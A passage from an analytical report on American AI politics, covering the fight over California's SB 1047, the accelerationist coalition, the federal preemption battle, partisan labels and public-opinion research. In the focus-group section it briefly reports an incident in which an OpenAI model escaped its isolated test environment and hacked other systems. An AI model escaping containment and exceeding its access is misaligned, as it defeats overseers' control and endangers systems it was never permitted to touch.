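Opponents also said that the bill would crush start-ups. Wiener answered that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter of 2 August, a16z objected that several start-ups it funded had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a model, not to a company's total funding, and a company that can spend $100 million on a single training run is not small. The firm's objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the July text set a computing threshold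 for it but no minimum cost. The August amendments added a minimum of $10 million.

The firm called the computing threshold arbitrary and cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers who use a tenth of the threshold today would cross it in about 20 months. The firm compared the rule to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. However, the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. As computing becomes cheaper, 10²⁶ operations will cost less than that, and models trained with that much computing would no longer have been covered. From 2027, the state could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the minimum cost.

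Some claims about the bill were false. Y Combinator said in its letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Andreessen Horowitz conceded in its August letter that Wiener was "generally correct", but argued that company officers would still have to swear to uncertain forecasts of risk. Lengerich had already made this reasonable point, and Wiener removed the perjury clause. Y Combinator also claimed that companies outside California would escape the rules. Wiener said the rules applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text did not say so, and the bill's definition of a developer indeed does not mention California.

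The House Democrats claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's campaigners answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill made no such demand and that the federal standards agency had published guidance in July. The April version had required developers to implement official guidance, so the claim may have come from an old draft. Wiener also mistakenly told the investors that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, when the bill allowed a suit over an imminent threat as well.

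Both sides commissioned polls that favoured them. A pro-regulation think tank described the bill as requiring safety tests and found about 70 per cent support in late August. In its poll, the Chamber of Commerce described start-ups paying "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and found 28 per cent support. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so neither result is strong evidence of public opinion.

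### The veto

The opponents had lost every floor vote, so they turned to Governor Newsom, who had warned in May against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object". After the final vote, the National Venture Capital Association asked him for a veto on behalf of hundreds of firms (*Request for Veto*, 2024). At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom in favour of the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

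Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it ignored smaller, specialised models. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, whether or not the models were used in risky settings. Meeting the first criticism would require a broader law than Wiener's, which few of the bill's opponents wanted. An override needed two-thirds of each chamber, and the Assembly had passed the bill with six votes fewer than that.

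Newsom also made concessions to the safety advocates. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* quotes him agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he appointed experts, including Li, to advise on new rules. Meyer and Staggenborg would expect a partial defeat like this to keep a movement going. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), published on the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) did promise to continue.

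The experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June, after review by supporters of SB 1047 such as Bengio and Lessig and by sceptics of catastrophic risk such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The report emphasised transparency. Wiener's next bill, the more modest SB 53, became law that September, and New York's similar RAISE Act followed in December. SB 53 kept the published safety plans, the incident reports and the protection for whistleblowers, a part of SB 1047 that the large companies had hardly attacked. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the shutdown requirement.

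### What was new in the opposition?

The opposition's most lasting product of 2024 was a political programme. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July during the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared that bad government policy was now the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups as opposed to Big Tech incumbents. This let investors argue on behalf of a more sympathetic group than themselves. It also answered the suspicion that AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, since opponents of regulation could now speak as those competitors.

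SB 1047 cannot explain the whole programme. Broadband Breakfast notes that the programme also defended cryptocurrency companies and opposed a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. Ben Horowitz had announced in December 2023, before the bill existed, that the firm would support political candidates who favoured technology. The firm also did not maintain the distinction between Little Tech and Big Tech for long. In November 2024 the firm and Microsoft jointly issued *AI for startups*, a policy statement that called for "market-based approaches" and praised open-source AI.

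Most of the organisations that fought the bill predated the dispute. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the signatories of one veto letter, and all but Context Fund were established business or free-market groups, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the R Street Institute. The established groups would probably have opposed a costly AI bill whoever had written it.

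The founders and investors are harder to explain as ordinary lobbyists, because nearly all the start-ups that signed Y Combinator's letter would have had no duties under the bill. The Markup found that no AI bill that year drew more disdain from the industry than SB 1047, even though the same legislature was considering AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decision tools that would have applied to far more businesses. Some of the hostility was plainly aimed at the people behind SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that when Y Combinator's Garry Tan saw a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, he wrote "EA just doing EA things". But start-ups that depended on free models from Meta also had money at stake, and Andreessen Horowitz's long August letter was almost entirely about law and costs.

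After the veto, Martin Casado, one of the firm's most vocal partners on the bill, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. But by February 2025 his firm had a head of AI policy, Matt Perault, whose job included promoting the Little Tech agenda. That September, Perault and McCune (2025) still argued in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models.

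## Who makes up the opposition, and is it a movement or a lobby?

The organised opposition to AI safety is mostly a coalition of investors, companies and free-market groups, with a small movement of online accelerationists attached to it. Its members want Congress rather than the states to write the rules for AI, and most of them oppose licensing, but they disagree about much else. Conservative populists refused to join, though they might have seemed likely allies while Republicans held power in Washington. In July 2025 they helped defeat the coalition's main demand.

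### Who joined, and why

Some members have money directly at stake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in start-ups that build or depend on AI, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Higher Ground Institute, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The chip maker Nvidia profits from almost any expansion of AI, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wants to sell advanced chips to Chinese customers. SB 1047 would have exposed Meta to extra legal risk because of its open models. Meta runs its own political network, which Gage described in September 2026 as the industry's largest, with more than $110 million.

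Other members have broader convictions. The Cato Institute and Americans for Prosperity oppose regulation in most industries, including AI. Advocates of open models fear that strict rules would leave only a few in control of the technology. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that AI systems will come to hold all human knowledge and so need to be as diverse as the press. Some China hawks, including scholars at the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, support AI because they want the United States to stay ahead of China.

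The online accelerationists organised most explicitly against AI safety. In early 2024 the founders of the Alliance for the Future, a new 501(c)(4) in Washington, published a manifesto in which they said they had "banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI". They warned of well-funded activists with connections in Washington, London and Brussels. The manifesto fits the countermovement theory unusually well because the founders named their opponents and gave opposing them as their reason for organising.

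### What they agree on, and what they don't

The AI companies' central demand is a single national framework. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) reports their argument that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and give China an edge. The Alliance for the Future also rejects licences and new agencies, which it expects established companies to use against newcomers. It wants the law to punish harmful acts regardless of the tool used. For example, courts try people who commit fraud by email, not the inventors of email. This approach suits fraud, which a court can deal with afterwards, but is much less useful against an irreversible disaster. The argument will therefore mainly persuade people who already think such a disaster unlikely.

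Members differ even on how far federal law should override the states. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explains that Americans for Prosperity organised a letter asking Congress for "targeted, temporary" preemption of certain state laws, which is far less than the ten-year ban on state regulation that Congress considered in 2025. Cato also took a moderate position after the midterms, when Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (2026) recommended light federal rules that would address the main concerns about AI and survive a presidential veto.

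Chip exports divide the coalition more sharply. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that Huang and David Sacks, the investor who served as the White House's AI adviser, favour selling advanced chips to China, while the American Enterprise Institute and Hudson oppose it. The coalition usually argues against regulation on the grounds that China must not catch up, and opponents of the exports think Nvidia's sales would help it do so. Supporters of rapid development also disagree about whether the government should own shares in AI companies.

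### Critics of "doomers" who want strong regulation

Many people who reject talk of extinction do not want to deregulate AI. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and three co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they built their systems and take responsibility for the results. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute likewise asks whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

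The investor Roger McNamee is closest to the accelerationists in his diagnosis but furthest from them in his remedy. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that McNamee, much like Andreessen, thinks a statistical process applied to stored data cannot threaten human existence. But McNamee believes AI companies encouraged talk of doom because they needed to look revolutionary to raise trillions of dollars, and he blames decades of shielding capital from regulation.

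These critics do weaken AI safety. Gage notes that the ethics and safety camps compete for regulators' attention and that old quarrels between them still hurt. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace AI safety and accelerationism to the same family of futurist beliefs. An accelerationist can therefore quote an ethics researcher against the "doomers", but can't expect that researcher to support a bill to preempt state laws.

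### Why conservative populists refused to join

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the provision. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri campaigned to remove it. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, sent congressional leaders a letter opposing it, which 16 other governors also signed.

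Their reasons had little to do with superintelligence. The governors endorsed Trump's goal of American "AI dominance" but would not give up their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told Woolf that Texas had just passed a law to protect children from AI, that the ban would undo it, and that the legislature would not meet again for almost two years. Populists also remembered how globalisation had closed factories, and Bannon warned of "technofeudalism", or rule by wealthy technologists. Some objected on religious grounds. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to create something greater than the human mind blasphemous.

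The NonZero Newsletter traces the split to an old conservative tension between free-market enthusiasts, who welcome disruption, and traditionalists, who distrust rapid change. The split deepened in 2024, when Silicon Valley donors joined Trump's coalition. The newsletter says Bannon has joined the AI safety movement, but populists in general have not. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025, for instance, wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly".

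Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republican defectors could remove the ban. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Ted Cruz, the ban's chief defender, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she abandoned it after Bannon and others protested to her office. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because most Republicans changed sides only once they knew they had lost. The American Conservative describes the typical elected Republican as pro-business, with no strong views on AI, and usually willing to side with the technology optimists. The populists mattered because the vote was close until the end.

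Their refusal also hurt the coalition later. Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future* recounts how conservative policy specialists who had formed a group chat to fight the ban stayed together after the vote. They met that September to prepare for a second attempt and adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection". In March 2026 they and their allies launched the Alliance for a Better Future, whose members include the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The attempt at preemption had itself provoked a countermovement, with a threat to respond to, a reversible policy to contest and institutional allies.

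The populists had less influence at the White House. A source told Axios that Humans First, another group that says it represents Trump's base, had no access or influence there (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

### Six factions or two sides?

Gage divides American AI politics into six factions. The Tech Right corresponds roughly to the accelerationists, and the AI Safety faction roughly to the safety advocates. The AI Populists object mainly to who controls the technology. The AI Ethics faction is most concerned with bias and discrimination. The MAGA Populists worry about children, data centres and the power of Big Tech. The Pragmatists influence the wording of bills and stay out of campaigns.

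The map is useful mainly because it separates groups that campaign finance trackers lump together as "pro-safety". Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions and technology workers and tries to make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates. Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, supports candidates of both parties who favour safeguards. The two groups might oppose the same candidate for different reasons.

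The map is less reliable on the opposition. "Tech Right" is a poor name for a network with a Democratic arm. Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to work for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The name also hides the dispute over chips and doesn't treat libertarians as a separate group. Gage mistakes the purpose of the Alliance for a Better Future by listing it as an ally of the Tech Right, apparently because it spent money on Republican Senate candidates. The group's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) commits it to protecting children and workers from AI. Companies don't fit neatly into factions either. While OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future, an OpenAI employee was the largest individual donor to Guardrails Alliance.

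Other accounts divide the field differently. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, separated people worried about the far future from those alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, rejects the idea of two opposing sides. McQue is right about what people believe, but people have to be for or against a bill, and on preemption the factions did form two sides. The theory of countermovements can still apply to six factions, as long as analysts don't count everyone who votes against the accelerationists as a safety advocate.

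### Movement, lobby or astroturf?

Diani (1992), in *The concept of social movement*, compared the leading definitions and found that they agree on three elements. A social movement is a network of informal ties among people and groups who are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity. Participants must see themselves as part of the movement, and outsiders must see them that way too, but they need not agree on everything. An interest group needs neither the informal network nor the shared identity, because it can pay staff to represent its members.

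Astroturf, named after a brand of artificial grass, is a campaign that a sponsor organises and passes off as spontaneous public support. The sociologist Edward Walker has studied the consultants who run corporate campaigns of this kind, both open and disguised. In *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America* (2012), he estimated that 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies used such consultants, most often when facing protest or controversy. Walker said that companies often "need to manufacture their own Baptists", applying to them the image of bootleggers and Baptists that Andreessen later used to attack AI safety. For-profit colleges, for example, created Students for Academic Choice when they came under scrutiny over student debt.

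Corporate sponsorship does not prove that supporters are insincere, since a company may pay to organise people who already agree with it. It matters more who started the campaign, whether it is open about its backers, and what its supporters would do unprompted. Deception is also risky. Walker and Stepick (2020), in *Valuing the Cause*, argue that having no real grassroots at all severely damages an organisation's public support.

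Effective accelerationism meets Diani's criteria for a social movement. It has no formal membership, its followers and opponents both recognise the name, and some followers campaigned against SB 1047. But the rest of the coalition does not share this identity. A libertarian scholar or a chip executive, for example, can want the same law without identifying as an accelerationist.

The coalition's money comes from very few people. Leading the Future had disclosed $75.8 million in contributions by September 2026, and Gage calculated that four people and one company had given 99 per cent of it. Its offshoot Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), claimed more than 500,000 grassroots supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had recruited them mainly through advertisements that cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar per supporter. The advertisements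 asked people to help America "beat China", and one said that Congress "must act now", a message that supporters of strict regulation might also have signed. Transformer's publisher takes money from donors who also support AI safety, but the figures came from Google and Meta.

Build American AI also paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to a Wired investigation described in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the group had about $50 million and announced a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, which would fund "grassroots engagement" among other things. Half a million people gave the group their details, but there is little sign that many would do more. On this evidence,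 Build American AI is close to astroturf, although its link to Leading the Future is public.

Research on climate politics suggests that an opposition with rich sponsors can still be a countermovement. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes opposition to climate action in the United States as a loose network of companies, think tanks, foundations and public relations firms. Elites often led it, but it also had an ideology and, in the American West, a popular base. Ranchers and miners resented federal control of land, and their Wise Use movement grew from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995.

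The AI coalition has companies, think tanks and consultants. It also shares an organisation with the climate case, Americans for Prosperity, which absorbed part of Wise Use. But it lacks an equivalent of Wise Use's ranchers. There are too few start-up founders to fill that role, and although building workers want jobs constructing data centres, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. The coalition qualifies as a countermovement in Brulle and Aronczyk's broad sense, but only its accelerationist wing qualifies under Diani's stricter test.

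AI safety's campaign organisations would not count as grassroots either. Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and by November Anthropic had given $40 million in total. Two former members of Congress run the group, which names no other donor. It has presented itself as fighting "Big Tech", which Transformer pointed out was at odds with its funding from Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

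The network behind these organisations is more like a movement. Safety advocates had online forums, student groups and a recognisable identity years before Anthropic paid for any campaign, and PauseAI's members protest in the street. Safety advocates also have factional quarrels, which Diani's definition allows for. Yudkowsky's allies want to shut down advanced AI development, while others regard Anthropic as the best hope of doing it safely. But the network has long depended on a few large donors, notably Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and many of the network's members are researchers or work for AI companies. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, but very few have joined the network.

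## What do the two sides call each other, and to what effect?

Each side describes the other as a small, wealthy group with too much influence over government and public debate. Accelerationists talk about "doomers", "decels" and a "doomer industrial complex", while their critics talk about "Big Tech" and "tech oligarchs". There is hardly any evidence that these names have changed public opinion. Message tests from 2025 and 2026 compared arguments about AI rather than names. In those tests, arguments about jobs, children and real incidents worked better than either side's grandest claims.

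### How opponents attack a frame

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) describes framing as central to understanding movements, along with resources and political opportunity. In a 2003 chapter, Robert Benford and Scott Hunt set out four ways to attack a movement's frame. Opponents can deny that the problem exists, blame something else for it, reject the proposed remedy, or attack the character of the people who raised it. The movement can ignore the attack, distance itself from whatever its opponents ridicule, embrace the insult, give the disputed words a new meaning, or malign its opponents in return.

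Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is an example of denial. It lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as disasters that people expected to destroy civilisation, and adds AI. Past false alarms are a reason to doubt new alarms, but they are weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of it.

In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and prominent critic of AI safety, attacked Eliezer Yudkowsky's character. She objected to a documentary that gave him the same standing as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and described him as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky did write some, but Geoffrey Hinton, an accomplished scientist, also warns of extinction, and the attack doesn't apply to Hinton.

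In a November 2025 exchange, safety advocates claimed that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks and needs rules. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money". He relied on Weiss-Blatt's calculation that a few donors linked to effective altruism had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk. As evidence that the money had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. His reply attacked the advocates' character and blamed the distrust on donors' money rather than on AI, without discussing the risks.

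Open Philanthropy, by far the largest of the donors, distanced itself from the image of doom. Its spokesperson praised technology for improving human life, then gave a milder warning that AI has enormous potential "but it also poses some unprecedented risks". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, defended the stronger warning, saying that a risk doesn't become less serious when some wealthy people believe in it.

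Sacks was right that a few donors paid for much of the network, but his poll does not show that they changed public opinion. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported the same two figures, and 40 per cent for Canada and 36 per cent for the Netherlands, so American attitudes were not unusual. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the donors emphasise.

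### Where the names came from

Before anyone applied it to AI, "doomer" was internet slang for people who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. It was an easy choice of name for AI safety advocates because they already called their estimates of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* used the name in the spring of 2023 to complain about alarming press coverage, and Marc Andreessen used it that June. It also spread beyond the accelerationists. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for regulating AI, accuses "doomers" in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* of speeding up AI by insisting that human-level systems were close.

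"Decel", short for decelerationist, came out of e/acc's online circles as a name for the movement's opponents. It covers everyone from supporters of safety testing to people who want to halt AI development, which makes moderate proposals sound extreme.

"AI panic" is a variant of "technopanic", an older word for exaggerated fear of a new medium. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* traces the supposed panic to a New York Times reporter's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, thought the chatbot's behavior was an ordinary software bug that happened to become one of the paper's most-read stories. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* connects such coverage to the strict AI bills that followed. Calling the reaction a panic shifts blame from AI to journalists. Safety advocates have since used the word "panic"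 against their opponents. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful model, Hashim's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

"Doomer industrial complex" echoes President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex". President Biden had already adapted Eisenhower's phrase in his January 2025 farewell address, warning of a "tech-industrial complex" and an emerging oligarchy. After Sacks applied "doomer industrial complex" to AI safety in November 2025, the start-up newsletter TWiST Ticker ran *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, which reported that safety groups were working with online influencers. The newsletter belongs to a podcast hosted by Jason Calacanis, who co-hosts another podcast with Sacks. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* made a similar charge against the Tarbell Center, which pays for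 journalism about AI, but did not show that the grants had made any article false.

The critics' names for the other side are mostly older. The theorist Benjamin Noys took "accelerationism" from a 1967 science fiction novel and began using it around 2010 to criticize certain left-wing and post-structuralist thinkers. "Big Tech" spread in the 2010s as politicians in both parties attacked the market power of companies such as Google and Amazon. "Tech oligarchs" became common after Biden's speech and President Trump's inauguration five days later, where several technology billionaires sat near him. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont began a "Fighting Oligarchy" tour the next month.

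Only "accelerationist" is widely accepted by the people it describes, and e/acc's founders chose it for themselves. Trade associations avoid it, partly because white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse use the same word. Some safety advocates jokingly call themselves "doomers", and one hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*, but most consider the word an insult. Hardly anyone accepts "decel" or "oligarch". Andreessen Horowitz responded to the label "Big Tech" by adopting the term "Little Tech".

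Benford and Hunt, in *Dramaturgy and Social Movements*, argue that movements are dramas about who holds power. The names the two sides call each other fit that description. People who say "doomer industrial complex" or "tech oligarchs" present themselves as outsiders facing hidden money, even when they work in the White House or have a billionaire's support.

### Four pairs of frames

When warned of extinction, accelerationists reply that delaying AI will mean losing economic growth and lives that AI could have saved. This reply assumes that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, which makes the danger harder to dismiss. Both concerns can be valid. A year's delay postpones cures by a year, and is justified only if it reduces the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh that loss. Neither side can reliably estimate the reduction.

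**Public safety against regulatory capture.** Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn rules or regulators to their own advantage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the charge that safety campaigns promote regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included two of the safety movement's main donors. Sacks has accused Anthropic itself of pursuing capture. The company says that all AI developers, including itself, need more scrutiny. Critics can make a similar argument about Sacks. Gizmodo noted that Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded, had financed a start-up that sold AI tools to federal contractors and mentioned his White House role in its press release. Such charges are a good reason to examine a rule's details, but they don't establish whether the public needs the rule.

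Safety advocates and AI populists ask why a few companies should decide something that affects everyone. Accelerationists answer that China will decide if America hesitates. Sacks warned that pessimism could lose America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). This argument appeals to voters' patriotism while implying that they have little real choice. It also doesn't always lead to deregulation. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining American chips. Some conservative men feared that domestic rules would leave China unconstrained, but most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

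Companies call fifty sets of state AI rules a "patchwork", a word that makes variety sound like bad workmanship. Defenders of state laws talk about self-government, or quote Justice Louis Brandeis's idea that states can serve as laboratories for policy. Neither frame closely matches its users' principles. Many Republicans who normally defend state power wanted Congress to override it, while many safety advocates would accept a single federal law if it were strict enough. The message that Engagious tested reflected the advocates' position, proposing that states act "if Congress does nothing".

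Both sides now claim national security. Accelerationists use it to argue for building faster, and safety advocates use it to argue for export controls and for testing models that might help someone make weapons. Governments also preferred the word "security", and in 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Both sides took up child safety too. Safety advocates did so as stories about chatbots and teenage suicide drew public attention, and Trump, in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, exempted child protection from the preemption he wanted from Congress. Sharing a frame makes some positions harder to defend, though it doesn't settle the dispute. After 2025, few politicians wanted to argue for overriding laws that protect children.

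### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He had complained that "artificial intelligence" was inaccurate and asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose a replacement. According to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026), he revised the poll the next day, after one of the proposed names offended some religious supporters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Trump also told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

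On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants were exempt. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a separate accord at the same time.

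Since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, the AI safety field has used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than humans in almost every domain. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it would be safe. Trump's order instead applied the name to everything that federal law defines as AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, such as a spam filter. If this usage caught on, a call to ban superintelligence would sound like a call to ban all AI.

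Trump probably did not intend this. His stated reasons were about prestige, and he didn't mention the safety advocates' use of the word. The change could even help the advocates by making their once exotic subject official. In early December, Trump said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

On 8 October, Trump posted, without further explanation, that the White House considered anyone who still used the old term "THE ENEMY!" (De La Garza, 2026, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*). The threat had little legal force because the order binds only agencies, and courts limit what a president can do to pressure the press and companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*).

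*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that most officials complied with the order but often mixed the two terms. The Energy Department announced "Super Intelligence" awards to 12 projects, half of which had "AI" in their names. The site menu on the White House's page for the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), still listed "Lead the World in AI" as a priority. Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near actual superintelligence, which would preserve the meaning that safety advocates need. The same week, Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

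The public doesn't seem to have adopted the name. EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) cites a CNN analysis in which people in all 50 states searched Google more for the old term than the new one. People search for words they know, so this doesn't show whether the new name makes them like the technology more. The same analysis put approval of Trump's handling of AI at 30 per cent, but that figure can't show the effect of the renaming without a comparison from before the order.

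### Did any of it change minds?

After more than three years of talk about doomers and panic, 64 per cent of Americans still wanted AI to slow down, according to an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). The names have not made the public comfortable with AI, but they may have slowed the growth of concern, which a single poll cannot rule out.

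Message tests give better evidence about frames. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise. Extinction came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. It also notes that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about AI and suicide appeared in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to build a public campaign for AI regulation, so the result went against the message their own movement had relied on.

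Weiss-Blatt has used similar research against the AI safety movement in the newsletter *AI PANIC*. One issue, listed on Reletter, cites a study of which AI harms mobilise people. Weiss-Blatt argues there that the study proves years of extinction warnings failed, and that the "doomers" are now changing their message. The charge of opportunism has some merit, since campaigners chose the new themes partly for their power to mobilise people. But a person can sincerely worry both about chatbots harming children and about humans losing control of AI.

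A message that fails to mobilise people may still persuade them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The respondents had chosen to attend, and few voters will ever go to such an event.

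Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals rated messages as they heard them. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment and hacked other systems. Participants who might have dismissed the danger as science fiction took it seriously. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully explain the different response.

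The accelerationists' promises did poorly in the same focus groups. Participants doubted the predictions about health, food and economic growth, and did not believe that AI would solve its own energy problem or make an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The groups were too small to show how the country would respond, but warnings about lost cures seem to have a similar problem to warnings about extinction, since in both cases people have to care about something they have not seen.

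Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 participants saw different accounts of AI. Present harms worried them more than future catastrophes, and reading about catastrophes did not distract them from present harms. This counts against the complaint by some AI ethics researchers that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing problems, at least among ordinary readers, though regulators with limited time may behave differently.

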